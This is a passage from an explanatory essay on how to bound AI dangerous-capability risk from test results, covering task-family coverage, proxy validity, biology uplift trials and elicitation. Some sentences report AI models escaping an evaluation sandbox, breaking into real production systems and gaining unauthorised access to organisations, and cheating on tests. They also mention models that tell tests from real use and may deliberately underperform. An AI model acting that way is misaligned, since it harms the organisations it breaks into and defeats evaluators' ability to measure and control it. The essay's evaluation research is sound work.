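| 30 | 324 | 1.9% |
| 60 | 354 | 0.97% |

If they had instead spread the 54 extra attempts according to the original test profile, only one would have gone to D and the bound would still be about 7%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) draws a similar distinction in a model of results from nine benchmarks for AI agents. Adding tasks averages out the error from the choice of tasks, but only adding benchmarks averages out differences between benchmarks.

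A family with no attempts is worse, because the results are compatible with any success rate there, including 100%, so its share of real attacks is added to the bound in full. Suppose 5% of the criminals' attacks are of an untested kind, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, and the other families' shares shrink in proportion, so that D's falls to 19%. The exact bound is then 5% plus 19% of 39%, or about 12.5%. With 15 attempts on the missing family and 51 more on D, all failures, the bound would return to about 1%.

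This remedy requires the testers to know that the family exists and to have some idea of how large it could be. The attempts within the family must also resemble real attacks of that kind, so the bound can depend heavily on how the testers define the families. Suppose all six attempts on D targeted electricity grids, but half of the real attacks on industrial systems target water treatment plants. If the testers count these as one family, the bound is 7.9%. If they count them as two, water treatment is an untested 10% of attacks and the bound is 13.9%. The testers cannot calculate which division is right, because that depends on whether the model's failure against a grid is evidence that it would also fail against a water plant.

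### How far the tests are from real use

Kaur makes the same point without dividing prompts into families. A model might give harmful answers to only one sort of prompt. If that sort almost never appears in the test set but makes up nearly all of the real traffic, the model will probably pass the test and then cause harm almost every time. A clean test can't rule out such a model, so Kaur insists on an assumption that links the test prompts to the real ones. In Bishop and Povyakalo's method, this assumption is that the tests within each family represent the real cases in that family, and that engineers know each family's share of real cases or can cap it.

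Kaur also compared the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a similarity score based on shared words, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the user queries. A neural network score based on meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. On both scores, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries.

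The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. The chatbot conversations are a sample of ordinary use, and good attack prompts should look quite different from requests for recipes or homework help. Kaur says that the measurement doesn't bound the distance to attackers' queries, and that an adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary traffic and close to real attacks. Researchers would need a large collection of real attack traffic to find out, and Kaur knows of none that is public. Kaur considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Even that collection would leave part of the question open, because similar wording is only a rough guide to whether a model will behave in the same way.

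AI developers can see some of this traffic on their own services. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used Google's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents. From these they chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service, and identified the stages that take attackers the most effort. They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model that is now far behind the best, on 50 exercises covering those stages.

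| Type of skill | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible | 40% |
| Writing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information about a target | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues note that existing evaluations focused mostly on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected evasion and persistence (staying inside a system unnoticed). A tester with the same focus would have measured the 6% success rate on exploitation and missed the 40% rate on evasion. With only 50 exercises, the individual rates are imprecise, and the evasion exercises may have been easier because they required fewer long sequences of exact commands. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that success in one family can be a poor guide to success in another.

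Even these records are an imperfect attack profile for the five criminals. The Gemini data came from known advanced hacking groups that Google had managed to identify, and the team chose its seven kinds of attack partly for their severity and for how much AI might help. Those are reasonable grounds for deciding which attacks to worry about, but they leave the frequency of each attack uncertain. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) faces the same difficulty in estimating how long attackers persist. It uses data on terrorists' preparations and on how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices, and warns that both are proxies because nobody collected them to study AI misuse.

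Testers who can't estimate each family's share of attacks may still be able to put an upper bound on it. If no family could make up more than 40% of attacks, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula requires 120 attempts in each family, all unsuccessful, to support a claim that the overall success rate is below 1%. That is 480 attempts for four families, compared with about 300 when the testers know the shares exactly.

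### Attackers who choose the weakest point

A fixed attack profile may be the wrong way to describe an intelligent opponent because attacks, unlike reactor incidents, are chosen. Criminals who find that the model is good at attacking industrial systems can stop trying anything else. Their attack profile is then 100% family D, and the relevant bound is 39%, regardless of D's share of past attacks.

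Past incidents are a particularly poor guide to future threats. If few criminals attack industrial systems today because it takes rare expertise, a model that supplies the expertise will change the mix of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues expect such a change because AI alters the resources each stage of an attack takes, and attackers adapt. An average of test results weighted by last year's incidents gives the least weight to attacks that were too difficult last year, which are the ones where a new model could make the most difference.

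On this view, the testers should bound the success rate in every family separately. To bound it below 1% in each of the four, they need 299 attempts per family without a success, or 1,196 in all. That is about four times the original number of attempts, which is a lot but not unreasonable. The total grows with the number of families, however, and no number of attempts covers a family that the testers haven't thought of.

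Relying on the worst family can also overstate the danger. Attackers have to discover where the model is strong, and the criminals have only three months. They also care about what a success is worth, so they may ignore a family with a high success rate if it offers no prospect of a ransom. The weighted average is probably closer to the truth for many unskilled users who try whatever comes to mind. The bound for the worst family seems more appropriate for a patient group that can experiment, or one that reads about other people's successes. Successful methods tend to spread, so a developer who relies on the average should explain why attackers would not shift towards whatever works.

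### When failure on easy tasks says something about hard ones

Both the average and the worst-family bound treat the families as unrelated. A 39% success rate on family D would require a model that fails all 294 attempts on web applications, servers and networks but breaks into more than a third of industrial systems. Most security experts would find this odd, since an attack on a power plant usually involves moving through an ordinary network first.

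The bounds fall sharply if the testers assume only that family D is no easier for the model than family C. All 60 attempts on C and D then count as evidence against a high success rate on D. The upper bound on the model's success rate on D falls from 39% to 4.9%, and the overall bound with D at 20% of attacks falls from 7.9% to 1.7%. If the untested family is also no easier than C, the 12.5% figure falls to 1.8%. The 300 failures don't support this assumption, because failing every attempt doesn't show which family is easier for the model.

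Goemans and colleagues rely on reasoning of this kind when they let developers test only the threat scenarios that need the least sophisticated capabilities. Whether it is sound depends on what one takes capability to be. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation presupposes some theory of capability, usually without stating it, and they set out several from educational testing. The theories lead to quite different conclusions about an untested task:

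| Theory | What determines success | What failure on the tested tasks implies elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | A true score plus random error | Nothing beyond tasks drawn from the same set |
| Difficulty model | One ability compared with each task's difficulty | Failure is more likely still on anything harder |
| All skills needed | Mastery of every skill the task requires | Failure wherever a missing skill is required |
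| Any skill is enough | Mastery of at least one suitable skill | Little, unless every route has been tested |
| Prerequisite network | Skills that depend on other skills | Failure on whatever builds on a missing skill |

The Rasch model, the simplest model of task difficulty, gives the probability of success on a task as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the AI model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. If testers have put an upper bound of 1% on the success rate for one family of tasks, the bound is 0.14% for a family two units harder and 7% for a family two units easier. Testers therefore need to know whether the other family is harder or easier, and they have to learn the difficulties from other AI models that sometimes succeed.

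The skill theories depend on the testers knowing which skills a task needs. Jo and Wilson show how easily an incomplete list of skills can mislead them. They tested seven open models on eight tasks and analysed the same results under different theories. When they linked recommending films only to social reasoning, they had to attribute poor scores on that task to weak social reasoning. When they added world knowledge as a possible cause, their estimates of the same models' social reasoning rose markedly. In the invented example, the model may fail family C because it can't plan an attack, which would matter for industrial systems too, or because it mishandles one piece of network software that those systems don't use.

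Jo and Wilson also point out that all of these theories treat mistakes as random noise, an assumption they consider somewhat reasonable for people. AI systems systematically violate it because their performance shifts with the phrasing of a question, the settings and the surrounding conversation. A run of failures may therefore come from one feature that all the test prompts share, in which case it is weak evidence of how difficult the tasks are.

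The evidence on whether AI models follow an order of difficulty is mixed. A single scale fits known tasks fairly well. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits a Rasch model to results on 250 security tasks and places 66 of them above the ability of the strongest agent, though that number ranges from 48 to 78 when the data are resampled. This placement means only that the agent should succeed on a task less than half the time, which is far from showing a success rate below 1%. *BRIDGE* (2026) links estimated difficulty to how long a task takes a person. It finds that models released in 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks of roughly one to two and a half hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of less than an hour. Success therefore declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp limit beyond which the model always fails.

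Predictions of whether a model will succeed get worse as the tasks become less familiar, as they are when testers have not tested a whole family of tasks. Researchers usually score these predictions with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields, and used the ratings to predict the results of 15 models. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used each task's description, code, tests and reference solution to predict whether coding agents would succeed.

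| What the predictor had not seen | Zhou and colleagues | Ge and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual questions or tasks from familiar benchmarks | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Whole types of task | 0.81 | not tested |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.70 and 0.74 |

Ge and colleagues call their forecasts for a new benchmark "a coarse first estimate". A score of 0.75 means the predictor ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. That is accurate enough to help design a benchmark, but much too weak to certify that a success rate is below 1%. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the decline to their data covering too few combinations of demands, and expect better coverage to help. Neither study tested cyberattacks.

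The difficulty estimates can also be wrong, because a task can look hard when it is impossible as written, marked too strictly or in an unfamiliar format. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) therefore calls its measure "apparent" difficulty. If the testers' family D contained broken tasks, every model would fail them, and D could wrongly appear at least as hard as C. Human ratings can mislead too, because models solve hard problems and still fail seemingly simpler ones. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) takes this as its starting point, although it also finds that human ratings of difficulty are easy to read from language models' internal activations, so models do represent something like the human order.

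*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of prerequisites. The study built combined tasks out of simple ones, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then putting it in capitals, and tracked when models reached a fixed accuracy on each during training. The prerequisite rule failed in 22 of 76 cases (29%), even though the dependency was built into the tasks. In these cases, the model reached the threshold on the combined task before reaching it on at least one component, and in three of them before reaching it on either. The models had at most 13 billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the figure may not carry over to hacking. An attack also usually allows more ways around a missing skill than a word puzzle does.

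The inference is strongest when every route requires the missing ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, which cannot process audio because of how it was built and trained. For less obvious cases, it proposes drawing a graph of how capabilities depend on one another before choosing the tasks. The testers in the invented example could check part of such a graph by running stronger and weaker models on families C and D. If every model that succeeds at D also does well at C, the assumption about difficulty has some support, but a single model that fails at C and succeeds at D would discredit it.

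*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends a hierarchical model when some tasks have far fewer items than others. Such a model is a compromise between treating families as unrelated and assuming a strict order of difficulty. After a clean run, though, its estimate depends mostly on the analysts' prior assumptions, so the testers would do better to report both figures, 7.9% without the assumption about difficulty and 1.7% with it.

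The testers hardly need the assumption for family D, since 54 more failed attempts would bring the bound below 1% without it. Arguments from difficulty matter most for kinds of attack that nobody has listed, because the testers can't run more attempts at those. But the testers are also least able to say which skills those attacks would require.

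## Whether failure on a proxy task predicts failure in the real world

A test with every task family in the right proportion can still mislead, because each task is a stand-in for a real attack. The testers in the invented example made 90 attempts to exploit known flaws in unpatched servers. That may be the right share of the total, but nobody watches a practice server for intruders, and the model can't get into it with a stolen password. Good coverage means the testers sampled the right kinds of attack, but it doesn't establish proxy validity, which is whether results on the stand-in predict results on the real task. The bounds for mismatched profiles depend on proxy validity, since they count each failed exercise as a failed attack.

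*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading AI evaluations as a biochemist reads experiments, by asking what they measured and which claims that measurement supports. For example, some biology tests ask a model to find errors that testers planted in published laboratory protocols. Success there is not direct evidence that the model could help someone whose experiment has failed. Similarly, many people who can't name the capital of Laos will pick Vientiane from a list of four cities. In both examples the test is probably easier than the task people care about, so a good score is weaker evidence of the capability than it seems. A claim that a model lacks a capability is at risk when the test is harder than the real task, because the model could fail the test and still do the task.

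### Tests that are easier or harder than the real task

If any model able to do the real task could also do the proxy, failure on the proxy is reassuring. For example, a model that can't break into an unguarded server won't be able to break into a guarded one. Success on such a proxy is ambiguous, because the guards might still have stopped the model. If the proxy is harder than the real task, success is alarming, but failure doesn't show that the model lacks the dangerous capability, because it may have failed on a demand that real attackers never face.

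The size of the error depends on the ratio k between the real success rate and the rate on the proxy:

bound on the real rate = k × bound on the proxy rate

If 300 failures with no successes put an upper bound of 0.99% on the model's success rate in the exercises, the bound for real attacks would be about 0.1% if the model succeeds at them one-tenth as often, and about 5% if it succeeds five times as often. The testers can't estimate this ratio from the 300 failures because they have no successes to compare. They would have to find people or stronger models that sometimes succeed at the exercises, and test them on something closer to a real attack.

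A proxy can also be easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others. If it makes even one demand that attackers can avoid, a model capable of the real task may fail it. Failure on a proxy that is easier on average therefore doesn't establish that the model lacks the capability.

### From written questions to laboratory work

In biology, the cheapest proxy tests are written questions. Early in 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Until about then, developers could cite models' poor scores on such questions to help rule out danger. Once models beat the experts, the scores no longer supported a claim that the models lacked a dangerous capability, and the question became whether their knowledge would help someone in a laboratory.

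Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether AI models helped novices do biology tasks at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with models and working with the internet alone, and 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds each worked under only one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also outperformed experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline.

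The absolute scores behind the ratio were low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the paper, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. However, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so more skilled users would probably have gained more.

Writing a protocol, the full set of instructions for an experiment, is closer to laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet. CSIS points out that the study measured protocol writing, not virus production.

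Real laboratory work also involves deciding what to do next when the evidence is messy. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked for the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria (interval 34% to 48%). One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the relevant knowledge, so a low score on this test is weak evidence that the model couldn't help a user who knows what to ask.

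*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind on physical work, the last step in this sequence. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 novices in Boston and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked on growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with AI models and 6.6% of the internet-only group.

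Few people had expected this result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the outcome, and the median predictions were 27% with models and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. High scores on written questions were evidently a poor predictor of what novices could do at the bench.

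### What the trials leave possible

The Active Site result is too imprecise to show that the models gave no help. Four of the 77 people with models finished, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. The ratio of success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The upper limit implies a success rate of about 17% with models, given the internet group's 6.6% baseline. That baseline is itself uncertain, and a standard interval for the difference between the groups (Newcombe's method) runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the models.

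"No significant difference" means only that chance could easily have produced a difference as large as the one observed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but few people finished. The trial therefore had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

A developer who wants to show that uplift is small has to choose the largest acceptable increase and show that the confidence interval for the increase lies below it. If the true rate were 6.6% in both groups, a trial would need about 180 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling at 95% confidence, and about 1,900 per group to have the same chance of ruling out an increase of two percentage points. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so a trial with 1,900 people per group is probably too expensive for testing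 a single model.

Partial progress gives more information than the few completions, and the group with models did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. On cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and those with models took about six days less on average. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, chosen after the trial, and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right for the people and models tested.

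AI developers' own trials are smaller and take place mostly on paper. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic describes giving biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol at 18 points where an error would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, and the best had two. Those written with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

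A protocol with two fatal errors would fail if followed as written, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect one would be hard to execute. The written test is easier than the real task in that respect, so failure on it is reassuring. But the test leaves out the feedback an attacker would get in a laboratory. A person there finds out that a step has failed, can ask the model why, and can try again, so some errors that are fatal on paper may delay a real group by only a few weeks.

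In a second trial, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. By the sampling bound for ten failures, the true share of such biologists who would produce such a plan could be as high as 26%. Later trials were also small. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from November 2026 with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model.

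| Trial | Participants and time | Compared with | Result | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 153 novices, 39 four-hour sessions | Internet only | 5.2% against 6.6% finished, ratio 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 novices, up to 13 hours | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Anthropic, virus protocol | 28 PhD biologists, 16 hours | Internet only, and an older model | 4.3 fatal errors, against 6.6 with the older model | None in the text |
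| Anthropic, catastrophic scenario | 10 PhD biologists, up to 16 hours | Earlier models' results | No plan met the standard | Up to 26% (sampling bound) |

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports another hands-on trial, in which Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular peptide. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier laboratory studies as pilots with ten or fewer participants, which is far too few to put a useful upper limit on uplift.

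### Who took part, for how long and with which model

The Active Site participants represent one kind of attacker, a novice working alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Anthropic's participants had PhDs but worked only on paper. None of these trials tested trained biologists using a model in a laboratory, although a trained group may be closer to success and so gain more from modest help. According to METR's post, trials of expert teams would probably be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

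Even for novices, the Active Site trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. It was easier because participants got a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, worked on separate tasks instead of a whole project, and used models without the usual safety filters. But they could not study outside the sessions or ask another person for help, and they had about 156 hours in all. A real attacker could work for a year, or pay someone to teach the basic techniques. So the trial's low success rates are not an upper limit for novices in general.

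The length of a trial matters because some laboratory skills take much longer to learn than others. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that manual techniques such as measuring small volumes take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. If so, a beginner needs roughly eight weeks to become competent, and an eight-week trial would end just as many participants were becoming able to use good advice.

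The AI's advice was often bad. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the transcripts and notebooks from the Active Site trial. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right DNA fragments for one task. Only 12 completed it, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

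The 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others might not have done as well with correct instructions. But choosing fragments is a computational step, and a better model can correct errors in it even if participants' lab skills don't improve. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and handle poorly written prompts much better.

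By the time a careful trial is finished, its models are usually out of date. According to METR's post, four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. The trial's null result can't support a claim that a newer model lacks the capability unless someone shows that the newer model gives no better help on the steps where the old ones failed.

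A trial can also compare a new model with an older one instead of with the internet. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of AI training software. Those with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The task was unrelated to weapons, but a similar trial in biology could update an older result without a new group working from the internet alone. Any doubt about the original trial would still apply to the updated result.

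### From isolated exercises to defended networks

Cyber evaluations often use capture-the-flag exercises on an isolated network. These exercises usually lack the staff and software that a real company uses to detect intruders. If a model solves 30% of the exercises but defenders would stop 90% of those intrusions, its real success rate is about 3%. Leaving out the defenders makes the exercise easier than the real task, so a success overstates the danger and a failure is more reassuring.

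Isolation also removes things that help attackers. The five criminals can buy stolen passwords, trick an employee, or scan thousands of companies and pick the worst protected. Suppose one real company in 50 has left a server open with its default password, while every practice server requires an exploit. A model too weak to pass a single exercise could still get into 2% of companies, about twice the testers' bound of 0.99%. The testers could include some badly protected servers, but they would need to know how common such servers are.

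Two disclosures in July 2026 provided some evidence about live systems. OpenAI reported that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they found information that helped them cheat on the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* then described three cases in which a Claude model under test gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

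These cases show that skill at exercises can carry over to production systems, and that a high score can mislead, since a model that steals the answers hasn't solved the exercise. They don't provide a value for k, because a list of successful intrusions omits the failures and doesn't measure how well defended each organisation was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to distinguish tests from real use, and concludes that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

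### Obstacles that tests leave out

Critics of alarming test results argue that real attacks are harder than any test. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder, to which AI can add some rungs but not others. A model can explain how to enrich uranium or help plan an experiment, but it cannot supply the centrifuges or the materials. Participants in the Active Site trial did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, so treating its success rates as the chance that a novice could make a weapon would overstate the danger.

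The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues applied this kind of discount. They considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. Under that fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. These estimates are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that informed people expect much of the uplift seen in a laboratory not to translate into actual harm.

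The reply is a good argument against treating every test success as a threat. It is a much weaker defense of a claim that a model lacks a capability, because attackers may have help that the tests left out, such as more time or a human teacher, and the obstacles the tests also left out don't cancel that help. A developer who relies on obstacles has also changed the claim from "the model can't help make a weapon" to "the attacker couldn't get the materials". The new claim may be true, but it depends on the controls on materials continuing to work. CSIS sees fewer such obstacles in cyberattacks, where the whole operation can take place online.

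There is also a case for harder tests. Easy proxy tasks can rule out a dangerous capability in a weak model, but a strong model passes them all, and decision-makers can still dismiss each success as unrealistic. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities and said that doing so by testing alone would take more hard tasks. METR's post on the Active Site trial recommends that researchers spend less effort proving that today's models are safe and more on working out how to recognise a dangerous one.

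Success would be much harder to dismiss in a laboratory test where novices using a model had to find a protocol, buy the equipment and produce a harmless virus without other help. But each added difficulty also gives a capable model another way to fail. If the test lasted three months and real attackers would take a year, failure could be less reassuring than failure on a simple written test. Added difficulty improves the test only if attackers would face it too, and testers will often have to guess whether they would.

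## How much capability testers fail to draw out

Even if every practice server were a perfect copy of a real one, the 300 failures would show only how the model performed with the testers' prompts, tools and computing budget. The criminals may have better prompts and tools, or a larger budget. The size of this elicitation gap depends on the attacker and the attacker's budget. Suppose the model succeeds at 5% of tasks for the testers, 10% for a gang that lets it work for longer and 30% for a state that retrains it. The gap is then 5 percentage points for the gang and 25 for the state. It may be zero or negative for an attacker with less skill and money than the testers.

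*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy that evaluations should approximate what the attacker in the threat scenario could extract from the model. Testers use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and they add fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. The policy still treats any one-off result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Claiming that a model lacks a capability requires a ceiling, so the developer also has to argue that attackers won't do much better than the testers did.

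### What users can extract and what real use can unlock

Redwood Research's essay distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation tries to draw out at least as much capability as any human attacker could by prompting the model, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation accounts for the possibility that a model may do better in real use without anyone trying harder, because real inputs trigger behaviour that the test did not. Testers use similar techniques for both, but the first needs a red team to represent the human attacker, while the second needs a deliberately pessimistic version of the model to represent how it might behave after release.

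In the invented example, human-bounding elicitation has to cover the criminals' better prompts and longer runs. A model that spends weeks inside a company's network and learns from what it finds there is an example of what generalization-bounding elicitation has to cover. Redwood Research worries that a model could acquire the ability to learn over such long periods as a by-product of training on shorter tasks. Testers might then have no way to train the model to show this ability in an evaluation.

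Fine-tuning may draw out a skill the model already had or teach it a new one. The difference doesn't matter for human-bounding elicitation, because an attacker who can run the same training gets the capability either way. It does matter for generalization-bounding elicitation, because real inputs might never supply that training, and the test would then overstate the danger.

Testers often prompt a "helpful-only" model, which developers have trained to comply with every request. According to Redwood Research, this training should remove habits that affect many tasks, such as a general reluctance to cause harm. It could miss a habit that appears only on a few critical tasks, and the main worry is that the model deliberately underperforms on those. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can also fail, because the model may have better strategies than the people it imitates. On RE-Bench, a set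 of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, and a model that learned to work like an expert might lose that advantage. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, lets a model find its own strategies, but only among those it happens to try.

### Where the shortfall comes from

Seemingly trivial testing choices can make a model perform worse than it could. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, cites a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format of the prompt moved some open models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The choice of scaffold also affects performance. In METR's tests (2024), GPT-4 did noticeably worse in two open-source agent programs, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, than in METR's own very simple program.

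METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) sort failures by how easily testers could fix them. Spurious failures are easy to fix and are not evidence of what the model can do. They include refusals, bugs that cut off the instructions, and giving up with most of the budget unused. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. METR also describes trade-offs, where a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For instance, a model that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens, the word fragments used to measure how much text a model reads and writes.

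METR recommends that testers first try to fix the main causes of failure on a development set of tasks. In the final test, they correct any spurious failure and rerun the task, or count it as a success, and let real failures stand. They then state that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to prove them wrong. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not checked whether failures can be divided into spurious and real ones.

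How testers treat spurious failures can decide whether they have a null result. Suppose 60 of the 300 invented attempts ended in a refusal. If the testers drop them, the bound rises only from 0.99% to 1.2%, but the other 240 attempts may no longer represent the criminals' attacks, because a model is most likely to refuse the most dangerous tasks. If the testers count the refusals as successes, the success rate is 20% and they can't claim the capability is absent. It would be better to rerun the 60 with a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

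### Measurements from 2023 and 2024

METR also made one of the first careful measurements of the gap, on 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 families. In the same simple scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded at 5% of the tasks before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and at 30% in its June 2023 release. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the rate to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that testers can't easily make a model much more capable once its developer has fine-tuned it competently.

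That conclusion was reasonable for GPT-4, but it never applied well to null results. METR kept some task families only if a similar agent had already succeeded on them at least once. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks where testers start with no successes.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) surveyed many techniques, including prompts, tools and scaffolds, and measured their benefits as compute-equivalent gains. This gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, mentions gains equivalent to five to twenty times the training compute. These figures are useful for comparing techniques, but they don't put a bound on the criminals' success rate unless someone also knows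 how success at break-ins grows with training compute.

### What larger token budgets find

More recent measurements have concentrated on how long a model may work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models released between April 2025 and April 2026 with budgets far above the usual ones. The agents could submit answers repeatedly, and they summarised their earlier work when it no longer fitted into memory. Six models took the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity:

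| Tasks | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
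| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software gains are small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual budget, even though that budget was tiny. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

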